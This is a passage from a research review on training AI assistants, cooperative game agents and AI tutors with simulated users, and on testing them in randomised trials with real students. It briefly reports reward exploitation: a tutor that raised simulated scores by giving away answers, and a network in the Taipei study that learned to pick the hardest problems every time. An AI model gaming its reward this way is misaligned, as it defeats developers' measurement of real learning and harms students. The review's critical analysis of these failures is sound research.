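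They also trained an assistant without a simulator, and this comparison is less favourable to simulation. The assistant wrote the next reply to recorded WildChat conversations and was rewarded for each reply separately. It met 61.0 percent of WildBench requirements, against 61.5 for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and it beat every assistant trained with a prompted simulator. WildBench favours this method because it also asks for one reply to a recorded conversation. In the cross-simulator test, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained without a simulator by 0.9 to 2.2 points. But anyone with enough recorded conversations to fine-tune a simulator could train the assistant on them directly, and no human test compared the two assistants.

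### How far the result reaches

The assistants were small, with 3 billion parameters, or 1.5 billion in a repetition that produced the same ranking on WildBench. A much stronger assistant might gain less from either simulator. Suh and colleagues appear to have trained each combination once, so their intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

The choice of simulator also mattered most for writing. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator led the one trained with the basic prompted simulator by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, with no clear difference in maths or coding. The human result may therefore overstate the benefit for tasks with a right answer. The human test also included only the weakest of the prompted simulators. Adding real openings and personas to that simulator closed about half the gap to the fine-tuned one on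 WildBench, so an assistant trained that way might well have beaten the untrained one with human users.

A later experiment by a different group found a much smaller advantage for fine-tuning the simulator. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with simulators built on Google's Gemma models. The assistant met 28.8 percent of WildBench requirements before training, 39.8 percent after training with a prompted simulator and 40.6 percent after training with a fine-tuned one. The 0.8-point difference between the simulators is about as large as the variation between repeated tests. The comparable difference was 5.1 points in Suh and colleagues' experiment, which used an assistant of the same size. Possible reasons for the discrepancy include the later experiment's smaller simulators, which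 had 4 billion parameters, and its use of a reward after every turn.

Naous and colleagues focused on a simulator that also rates the assistant. Before each message, the simulator writes a private reaction and a score from 1 to 5, and the score can replace the separate judge as the reward. This cut the computation for training by more than half and gave the highest average, 41.4 percent. On conversations that people had rated, the simulator's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 for a prompted simulator of the same size. A correlation of 0.38 is still weak, and training on these scores rewards the assistant for pleasing its simulated user. Naous and colleagues didn't test the trained assistants with people.

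### A prompted simulator that did help

Training with a prompted simulator can produce gains that people notice. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to ask about a user's needs instead of guessing them, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. To judge a possible reply, they simulated the next turns of the conversation and scored where it led:

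R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + I,

where S measures success at the task, the middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and I is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the conversation was.

Looking ahead matters because a good question gets no immediate reward. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Without asking, the untrained model writes code that makes everything lower case and deletes common words. The trained model asks how the user wants the text handled. Neither reply is a correct solution, so both have S = 0 if scored immediately. Two or three simulated turns later, only the conversation with the question has reached working code.

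In simulated document editing, training raised the document's overlap with the target text from 32.2 to 36.8 and doubled the model's interactivity rating from 0.46 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues then had 201 Mechanical Turk workers write a document with the untrained model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. Each worker talked to one assistant for at least eight turns and rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

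Wu and colleagues report that satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent, which appears to be the difference between the 56.9 percent of workers who rated their document very good with the trained model and the 39.3 percent who did so with the untrained one. The shares who rated it at least good were almost the same, 91.4 and 88.5 percent. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people, and a difference of 17.6 points between groups of that size is of borderline statistical significance. With the trained model, workers also finished 10.4 percent sooner than with the untrained one and 15.6 percent sooner than with the prompted one, which they criticized for repeating questions. Some said the trained model also made them repeat information.

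Suh and colleagues took their basic simulator's prompt and their writing tasks from this study but got different results, most likely because the rewards differed. CollabLLM rewarded brevity and interaction directly, while Suh and colleagues' judges scored general helpfulness. An assistant can learn to ask questions by training with a simulated user who withholds details, but only if the reward favors asking. The base models, training methods and forms of rating also differed, and Wu and colleagues tried only one simulator, so their study can't show how much better a fine-tuned one would have done. The two human results are also closer than they look, since both are compatible with a small gain.

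### Cooks who practised with themselves

Both of these human studies rely on people's opinions, but in games researchers can count the actions players take. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft without being told what they have in mind. In a human study, participants needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house with its help. The longest series of such tests uses a game set in a kitchen.

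Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and deliver it, and both score 20 points. The game involves no conversation, but the training problem is the same.

Agents trained against copies of themselves had beaten champions at Go, but Carroll and colleagues argued that this success wouldn't carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In their example, the agent chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, it chooses the move that earns 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but the partner errs and they get 1.

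In one study of a cooking game, some agents trained with copies of themselves and others with a model that imitated recorded human play, which is roughly equivalent to a fine-tuned simulator. The agents then played with a second imitation model, trained on different recordings, and with 60 people. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies and far worse with the imitation model. One used only the top pot and waited for it while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents played as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into their partner until the partner gave way.

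When paired with people, the agent trained on the imitation model scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the inflexible agents' habits and stepped out of the way, which the imitation model couldn't do. The simulator ranked the agents correctly but underestimated the worse ones because it was less adaptable than a person.

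### Practice with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results without recordings of human play. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved each one at the start, middle and end of training. The resulting 96 partners ranged from unskilled to expert and had different habits, such as which way they turned or which pot they used. The researchers then trained a new agent to work with all of them, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play.

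In the human test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with a mixture of agents. Fictitious Co-Play delivered more soup than any rival, including an agent trained with an imitation model, and people preferred it. When the unskilled partners (the early and halfway versions) were left out of its training, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. People often stand still in these games, and training only with experts doesn't prepare an agent for that. The comparison with the imitation-trained agent is somewhat unfair, though, because the imitation model had learned from only about a third as much human play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues' model.

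The partners in Fictitious Co-Play varied in skill and habits, but all played to score points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows the agent playing with a person who prefers to cook tomato soup. The agent drops onions into the pot anyway, producing a soup that is worth nothing. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the agent instead trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. The paper reports that in the ring kitchen it was the only agent to score more with people than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner.

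Carroll and colleagues' imitation model may have helped just by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but later work supports it. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Ellis and colleagues also trained the agent on situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. They concluded that most failures with new partners in Overcooked happen because the agent has never seen such situations, so they consider the game a poor test of coordination. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes agents that practised only with themselves, but in a vast number of randomly generated kitchens. They cooperated better with people than agents trained with many partners in one kitchen did.

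Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. They also trained it to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires it to anticipate its partner. With 73 people in two kitchens, it scored higher than five earlier kinds of agent, including Fictitious Co-Play, and people rated it the most adaptable. New methods usually come first in the studies that introduce them, but here four of the five earlier kinds had the advantage of having trained in the test kitchens, which the new agent had never seen.

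Even successful methods tend to score lower with people than in simulation. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports this drop in a test with 40 participants and attributes it to differences in their experience with the game. Training with varied, imperfect partners still improved results with people, so the improvement carried over from simulation better than the absolute scores did.

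This kind of variety is harder to produce in conversation, because personas played by one language model share its habits. Suh and colleagues' personas provided only part of the benefit of fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned simulator was both more varied and more like real users, so we can't tell from the experiment whether variety or realism explains its success.

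## Randomised trials of AI tutors with real students

Unlike a round of the kitchen games, a lesson doesn't end with a visible score, because its result is what the student can do afterwards without the tutor. A simulated student's test is a poor substitute, because a tutor can raise the score by giving away answers, as TutorRL did. To find out whether a tutoring reward measures learning, researchers have to teach some real students with the tutor and others without it, then give both groups a test to take alone.

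### How a trial measures learning

A randomised trial uses a lottery to decide which students get the tutor. If students could choose, keener ones might choose it more often, and they would do better on the test with or without it. The lottery spreads keenness and other differences between students, measured or not, about evenly between the groups. If the scores then differ by more than chance would explain, the tutor caused the difference.

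What the comparison group gets matters just as much. An AI tutor might work better than no help but worse than a good textbook or a human tutor. Students also have to take the test without the tutor, because they can do very well when practising with AI without learning any more.

Researchers usually report the result as an effect size in standard deviations (SD):

effect = (average of tutored group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores.

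If exam scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the tutored group averages 63 while the control group averages 60, the effect is 0.15 SD. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) collects benchmarks for effect sizes. The median effect in 747 randomised trials of educational programmes is 0.10 SD, and the average effect of structured human tutoring is 0.29 SD. The average effect in fourteen experiments on generative AI and learning is 0.19 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.29.

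Trials usually average over everyone with access to the tutor, including students who never open it. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment with 211 undergraduates, about 70 percent of the students with access to AI used it. Students with access gained an average of 0.28 SD on a test straight afterwards, which implies a gain of about 0.41 SD for those who used it. A simulated student always uses the tutor, so a simulated gain corresponds at best to the gain among students who used it.

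Trials also need many students to detect small effects. A trial needs about 700 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD, or somewhat fewer if the researchers can adjust for earlier grades. A developer who changes a tutor every week can't run a trial of that size on every version.

### LearnLM in five UK schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial that Google's LearnLM team and Eedi ran in May and June 2025. Eedi is the platform whose chats Scarlatos and colleagues used to build their simulated students. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools, and the tutor was LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fine-tuned for teaching.

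On Eedi, pupils work through short units of multiple-choice maths questions. Each unit builds on the one before. If a pupil gets the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gives help and then shows the same question again. After a second wrong answer, the pupil gets up to two tries at a new question on the same topic.

The trial randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group needed help, it randomly assigned that session either to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM with a human tutor supervising. In the supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted every message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. The same 17 qualified teachers tutored alone and supervised LearnLM. The pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but their screens looked the same in both kinds of session.

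The supervisors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4 percent if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

| Share of pupils answering correctly | Written hints | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33% |
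| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 67% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils tackle a new topic without help. Supervised LearnLM leads human tutors there by 5.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimate a 93.6 percent probability that it is better. This is encouraging, but the trial doesn't rule out a difference of zero.

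An experienced teacher supervised LearnLM in every session and changed about a quarter of what it wrote, so the result is for the model and teacher working together. The trial also can't show the effect of months of tutoring, because the second lottery gave the same pupils both kinds of session. Several supervisors said they had picked up ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in their own sessions, the measured gap would be smaller than the true one.

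The supervisors' edits show how LearnLM misjudged real pupils. The most common reason for an edit, at 44.3 percent, was pacing. LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had had enough, and one tutor said that "quite often the students just got frustrated". Another 19.5 percent of the edits changed the tone.

### A Python course in Taipei

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to optimising a tutoring system against a model of the student and then confirming the gain in a trial. However, they optimised the order of practice problems rather than what the tutor says.

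Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course in the first half of 2025. They all had the same video lectures, the same GPT-4o chatbot with instructions not to give away answers, and the same 40 practice problems for each of ten modules. Homework usually required 15 of the 40. Random assignment determined only how the platform chose the problems. One group got them in a fixed order from easy to hard, while for the other a program picked the difficulty of each next problem from four levels.

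The program describes a student with three numbers. Two of them, c₁ and c₂, say how many serious attempts the student needs to solve a standard problem. The student needs c₁ + c₂ attempts at the start of a module and approaches c₂ with practice. The third number, τ, is the speed of learning. If E is the current number of attempts and a is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), then after solving it

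E_new = c₂ + (E − c₂) × exp(−τ(1.2 + a)).

The program can't observe these numbers, so it keeps a set of candidate students based on earlier data and gives more weight to those that match the real student's behaviour. A language model provides the evidence by counting the student's submissions that changed something important in the code, ignoring fixes to typos and formatting. Before choosing a problem, the program tries each difficulty level in 50 simulated futures of ten problems and picks the level with the highest average reward.

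The reward is 1 when the difficulty matches the student's progress, and 0.25 less for every level it is off. Progress depends on the fraction of the initial gap that remains, (E − c₂)/c₁. The right level is easy while this fraction is above 0.6, medium down to 0.4, hard down to 0.2, and very hard below that. For a student with τ = 0.3, the remaining fraction falls from 1 to 0.70, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.10, so the ideal sequence is two easy problems, one medium, one hard, and then only very hard ones. A student with τ = 0.1 should get five easy, two medium and two hard problems before the very hard ones.

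Since E falls faster when a is larger, harder problems always teach this simulated student more. A program rewarded for simulated learning would therefore give everyone the hardest problems. Chung and colleagues rewarded a suitable difficulty instead, partly to keep students engaged, but a neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in the same simulation exploited this reward too, by learning to choose the hardest level every time.

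This follows from the reward formula. With τ = 0.3, a very hard first problem earns only 0.25, but the simulated student learns so much from it that the second earns 0.75 and every later one earns 1. The average over fifteen problems is 0.93 out of 1. The researchers had to add a penalty for setting hard problems early. A real beginner given three very hard problems at the start of a module might have stopped.

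In the trial, students whose problems the program chose scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam, taken on paper with no devices in the room (standard error 0.067, 95 percent interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). Chung and colleagues say 0.15 SD could equal six to nine months of schooling, but they get this by dividing by a typical year's progress in general skills, which is a doubtful benchmark for a Python exam.

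The figure comes from 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. The researchers left out 94 who didn't take the exam, 29 they flagged for cheating, and 154 final-year students on a shortened course, for whom the program worked only about half the time. Their preregistered plan covered the first two exclusions but not the third. The exclusions removed similar shares of both groups (26.7 and 26.2 percent), so they probably didn't bias the comparison. Leaving out the final-year students is reasonable, but the effect is not statistically significant when they are included.

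The simulation ranked the two methods correctly. On pilot data, the program's choices earned an average reward of 0.942, compared with 0.578 for a fixed order. But this reward measures agreement with the researchers' own rule about difficulty, so a fixed order was bound to do badly. Another program that looked only one problem ahead earned 0.931. The trial didn't include it, so the simulated futures may have added little, and a simple adaptive rule might have done as well.

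The gain may also have come from students working harder, which the student model leaves out. Its simulated student never loses interest or gives up. In the trial, both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the students with the adaptive order spent more time on them and made more attempts. A statistical analysis attributes nearly all of the exam gain to this extra effort, but that isn't conclusive because the trial didn't randomise effort.

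Chung and colleagues also randomised the chatbot's teaching style. One version had students discover things for themselves, another drilled them with immediate feedback, and the third acted as a fellow learner. They found no meaningful difference in exam scores or engagement, although all three versions shared the rule against giving answers. Changing the order of the problems did help in this course.

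### Other trials, including some with no effect

According to Contractor and Reyes, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared their AI tutor with in-class active learning in a college physics course. Students learned more with the AI tutor. Active learning is a stronger comparison than business as usual, which many trials use. However, the students decided how long to spend on the task, so the result combines the effect of the tutor with the effect of any difference in study time.

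The largest of the trials took place in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classes. Researchers asked the teachers of half the classes to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons. Their students scored 0.258 SD higher than those in the other classes. Because the researchers randomised whole classes, they had only 48 units to compare, and the 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 0.03 to 0.49. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the analysis followed 1,423 students from start to finish, and attrition was unrelated to group. As in the Eedi trial, the result reflects the combined effect of teachers and software.

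A trial in England compared an AI tutor called Medly with ordinary revision for GCSE science, the exams that pupils take at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports an effect of 0.33 SD in Medly's favour, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.48. But only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test also took the last, and the control group lost more of its students (33.2 percent) than the Medly group (27.7 percent). This could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whether the control group lost mostly stronger or weaker students.

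*StudentBench* (2026) uses the same method to rank AI models. It assigns learners preparing for the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and divides those with AI tutors among different models. It concludes that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, but counts gains as equivalent if they differ by less than 0.25 SD. The whole effect in Taipei would count as no difference by that standard. A benchmark like this replaces simulated students with real people, but it would probably need far more learners to distinguish between two good tutors.

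Some trials have found little benefit. Schmucker and colleagues (2024) built a tutoring system in which two AI agents work through a lesson script. The system held students' attention better than reading did, but students didn't learn significantly more in the short term. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not by itself lead students to have substantial tutoring conversations.

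Other null results may never have reached a journal. Chung and colleagues point out that the studies in one meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education typically had about 36 students per group. With groups that small, an estimated effect must be nearly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the published studies will exaggerate the benefit. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, cites a study that found no evidence of an effect of ChatGPT on learning after correcting for this bias. *LLAMA LIMA* itself concludes only that AI may help, particularly as part of regular teaching.

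### How many studies measure learning

Most research on AI tutors falls well short of a trial. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) audited 88 studies published by the end of August 2026 and rated each by the strongest claim about learners that its evidence supports.

| Level | Evidence | Studies with this as their highest level | Studies at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
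| 1 | Single components or replies work as intended | 12 | 100% |
| 2 | The teaching is good, by the judgment of people or models | 49 | 86.4% |
| 3 | Students, real or simulated, do better on the task or behave differently | 17 | 30.7% |
| 4 | Real students learn more, by a measurement | 9 | 11.4% |
| 5 | The learning carries over to new material or lasts | 1 | 1.1% |

Of the 88 studies in the audit, 87.5 percent evaluate teaching quality in some way, but only ten (11.4 percent) measure what people learned, and one measures transfer or delayed retention. However, many of the studies present a dataset or a method and never claim that anybody learned anything. Among the 34 that report some result for the student or the task, 29 percent measure human learning. The audit also misses some trials, including the Eedi trial and the one in Sierra Leone.

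Fourteen of the studies use simulated students, and none of those goes above level 3. Of the fifteen that train or optimise a tutor, only the Taipei study reaches level 4. Adak and colleagues don't count the Taipei study among the fourteen, although its program simulates the student before every choice.

No tutor that learned its dialogue by reinforcement learning on simulated students appears to have been tested in a trial with real ones. TutorRL is at level 3. Macina and colleagues tested EDUARDO's tutors on other simulated students, and Yang and colleagues had chess players rate their tutor's advice.

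A related study, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), focused on checking the simulator. Four education experts compared replies from real students, the study's simulated student and an older simulator. They picked the real student 42.1 percent of the time and the new simulator 41.7 percent. This is good evidence that the simulated replies look real, but it doesn't show whether a student would learn from the tutor.

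### What simulators reward and what helped students

No trial tests these tutors directly, but the trials give some evidence about the rewards used to train them. TutorRL's reward was the student's success on the same problem after the lesson. The Eedi trial measured almost exactly that with real pupils, and human tutors beat written hints by 25.8 points. On the first question of the next unit, when pupils had moved to a new topic, the lead was only 4.5 points. Supervised LearnLM led human tutors by only 1.8 points on the same question, but by 5.5 points on the next unit. A reward based on the same question would therefore have given a developer little reason to prefer LearnLM.

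EDUARDO's test on a new problem is closer to the Eedi measure that matters, so the trial supports that change. Evidence from real students also supports penalising a tutor for giving away answers. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered students towards using the same AI tool as a tutor or towards working things out themselves. Later test scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of them. One of those four used a prompt that withheld answers, and its gain was 0.18 SD.

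Simulated students are least informative about real students' patience. EDUARDO's training more than doubled the share of the tutor's moves that ask the student to justify a step. Supervisors on Eedi often had to cut such questions, because pupils who already had the right answer wanted to move on. A simulated student doesn't get bored, so training on one doesn't teach a tutor to stop asking. EDUARDO does penalise long messages, but a series of short questions can be just as tiresome.

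Simulated students also always turn up. The problem with Khanmigo was that many students with access hardly used it, and in Taipei the gain seems to have come from students putting in more time. A tutor that makes a student want to do another problem may help more than one that explains the current problem slightly better. A reward based on one complete lesson with a simulated student can't measure this difference.

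It is also easy to read too much into simulated comparisons of teaching styles. *BEAGLE* (2026) tested five tutoring conditions on ten simulated students each. Five of the ten reached a solution with an ordinary language model, two with one tutor based on machine learning, and three with no tutor. The paper includes the caveat that people may respond differently. Even for simulated students the result is weak, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as five against two about a third of the time.

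The Eedi trial could also be used to test simulated students. A researcher could give them the same units with hints, messages from a human tutor or messages from LearnLM, and check whether the differences in their results match those among the pupils. But the only difference large enough to reveal a bad simulator is between hints and tutoring on the second try at the same question, and a simulated student could reproduce that difference just by copying the answer from the chat.

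## Follow-up studies: short-run outcomes and later effects

The trials of AI tutors tested students at different times, from the next question on Eedi to the end of a five-month course in Taipei. Agents are usually scored at the end of the conversation, but schools mostly want students to know more next term, and shops want customers who don't have to call again. Even when the counterpart is a real person, an agent that raises the end-of-conversation score may leave the later result unchanged or make it worse.

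### When an early result can stand in for a later one

A surrogate outcome is a quickly measured result that stands in for a later one that matters more. Cancer researchers use the size of a tumour as a surrogate for survival, and education researchers use test scores as a surrogate for earnings. The usual condition for trusting a surrogate, which Prentice stated in 1989, is that the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early one. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome, then

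p(Y | S, W) = p(Y | S).

Once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a person received does not help to predict what happens later.

An invented example shows how a chatbot could improve students' practice results but lower their exam scores. Students attempt ten practice problems, and their exam score is 20 points plus 4 for each practice problem they worked out themselves. Without a chatbot, a typical student works out four problems, gets those four right and scores 36 in the exam. With a chatbot, the same student copies four answers and works out only three problems, getting seven right in practice but scoring 32 in the exam.

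A researcher with records from before the chatbot would find that each additional correct practice problem was associated with 4 more exam points. They would then predict that the chatbot raises exam scores by 12 points, when it actually lowers them by 4. Counting only the problems that students solved alone would fix the prediction in principle. But in the old records that count always equals the number of correct answers, so the researcher couldn't tell from those records which of the two matters for the exam.

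Economists often combine several surrogates, as Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) do in *The Surrogate Index*. Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who got the treatment and how they did early on. The other is a set of ordinary records that contain the early results and the later outcome. From the records, the researcher estimates the average later outcome for people with each combination of early results. This prediction is the surrogate index, and the estimated long-term effect is the difference in its average between the treated group and the control group. In the simplest version, with two surrogates,

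effect on Y = b₁ × (effect on S₁) + b₂ × (effect on S₂),

where b₁ and b₂ come from a regression on the ordinary records. The method also requires early results to predict later ones in the same way in both sets of data, which records from before the chatbot would not do.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme that ran in four parts of California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from the other three. Using only employment, earnings and welfare receipt from the first six quarters, they came close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. They could check this only because the participants had been followed for that long. When an experiment doesn't include the later outcome, researchers cannot detect a violation of Prentice's condition from its data. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building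 a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several earlier studies. Building one for AI tutors and service agents would first require some long follow-up studies.

### Higher practice scores and lower exam scores

A field experiment in a Turkish high school produced much the same pattern as the invented example. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was very similar to a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

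The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only notes and a textbook. The second could also use GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had a prompt containing the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of the answer. The following table uses scores from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, converted to points out of 100. Each chatbot row shows the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect.

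| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with the textbook, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and made almost no difference to exam scores, with a 95 percent interval from about −3 to +2 points. The two chatbots ranked in the same order in practice and on the exam, but they were well ahead of the textbook only in practice. A developer who rewarded a tutor for correct practice answers would have been rewarding gains that disappeared when the students worked alone.

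The researchers considered two explanations for the harm. GPT Base's wrong answers might have misled students, or students might have relied on it instead of learning to solve the problems themselves. When the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, a request for the answer, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Students did much worse in practice on the problems where it made errors of logic. But those errors made little difference to the harm in the exam, so Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation. If they are right, a newer model that solves every problem would raise practice scores further without removing the harm, and students might copy from it more.

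Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. So a satisfaction rating at the end of practice would have been no safer to use as a reward than the practice score.

The experiment shows what can happen when help stops suddenly, but not whether the loss would last, because the exam came in the same session as the practice. Training on single lessons, as with EDUARDO's tutor, gives a tutor no incentive to prepare students for help stopping suddenly.

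### A week later

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, and tested them again about a week later. All the pupils used a maths platform called NUMI, with videos, practice problems and worked solutions. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor that withheld answers. In a separate random draw, half of the pupils were required to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Each pupil practised one of two topics, also assigned at random. The later test had two questions on each topic, so the topic a pupil had not practised served as a comparison.

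Among pupils without the AI tutor, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who reached a streak in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points and the number of questions completed that day by 4.6. A week later, the rule had no detectable effect. Oreopoulos and colleagues can't tell how much of this was due to forgetting and how much to lucky streaks, but luck could account for a lot. A pupil who learns nothing and gets each question right half the time has a 25 percent chance of three in a row within five questions and a 51 percent chance within ten.

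The AI tutor's early results depended on the outcome measured. Among pupils who had to reach a streak, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake than those on the platform without AI. But they took almost three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer and were 10.4 percentage points less likely to reach a fifth question.

On the delayed test, 40.2 percent of pupils with the tutor correctly answered the question matching the first exercise, against 37.0 percent of those without it. This gain of about three points could still be due to chance (p = 0.065). It is not much smaller than the 4.3 points that pupils with neither the tutor nor the rule gained from practising. On the topic they had not practised, there was almost no difference between pupils with and without the tutor. The test had only one question per exercise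 and topic, too few to measure small effects well.

### Two years with Khanmigo

The same research programme ran a much longer trial. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed remedial maths pupils in 18 middle schools in the county for two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and practice software.

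Pupils in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more in a school year. Earlier research found similar gains per hour of practice on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The median pupil sent Khanmigo a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake, and 14.5 percent of all messages asked a mathematical question or included a step of reasoning. The trial measured the effect of the whole package, so it can't rule out that the tutor helped the pupils who used it.

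The trial also shows how hard it is to measure whether a small gain lasts. The estimated effect was 0.020 SD in the first year and 0.005 SD the following autumn. The autumn estimate had a standard error of 0.030, so it is consistent with all or none of the gain lasting through the summer. The trial would have needed roughly seventeen times as much data to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.020 SD.

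People also drop out of long studies. Pupils leave the remedial sessions once they improve enough, so if a programme works, the pupils it helps most leave sooner. Comparing only those who remain would therefore compare the treated pupils who had gained least with a fuller range of control pupils. To avoid this, Oreopoulos and Low kept every pupil in the analysis after their first term in the sessions, even if they later left. When they looked only at pupils still in the sessions, the treated pupils' starting scores were noticeably lower than the control pupils', by 0.088 SD instead of 0.044 SD.

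### Negotiators who meet again

If the same parties will bargain again, a negotiator's points are also a surrogate outcome. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated in two rounds and reported their "subjective value", meaning how they felt about the deal, themselves and the relationship. People who felt better after the first round earned more in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterparts, even after adjusting for first-round earnings. How people felt also predicted whether they wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, but first-round earnings did not.

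Training with a tougher partner barely changed the score of Chawla and colleagues' agent but left the people who negotiated with it more satisfied. If human bargainers are any guide, that satisfaction would have mattered more in a second negotiation, which the experiment didn't include. Training an agent on points alone therefore risks missing effects on later negotiations.

The finding is weaker evidence for pleasing the counterpart than it may seem. Curhan and colleagues did not assign satisfaction at random, so people who are easy to get on with may enjoy bargaining more and also be better at it. The satisfied negotiators themselves also earned more the next time. The joint gain rose too, but if an agent leaves a customer happy, the customer might take most of that gain.

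Other experiments suggest that being tough in a first meeting can help later. Van Kleef and De Dreu (2010) found that people demanded less of a partner who had expressed anger in an earlier negotiation than of one who had shown no emotion, which supports the idea that people give way to a partner who seems tough rather than try to get even. Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, found that a profitable or unprofitable exchange changed people's feelings and their opening positions in a later negotiation. These results can all be true, since people may concede to an angry partner when they have to face them again but avoid them when they have a choice, as customers usually do.

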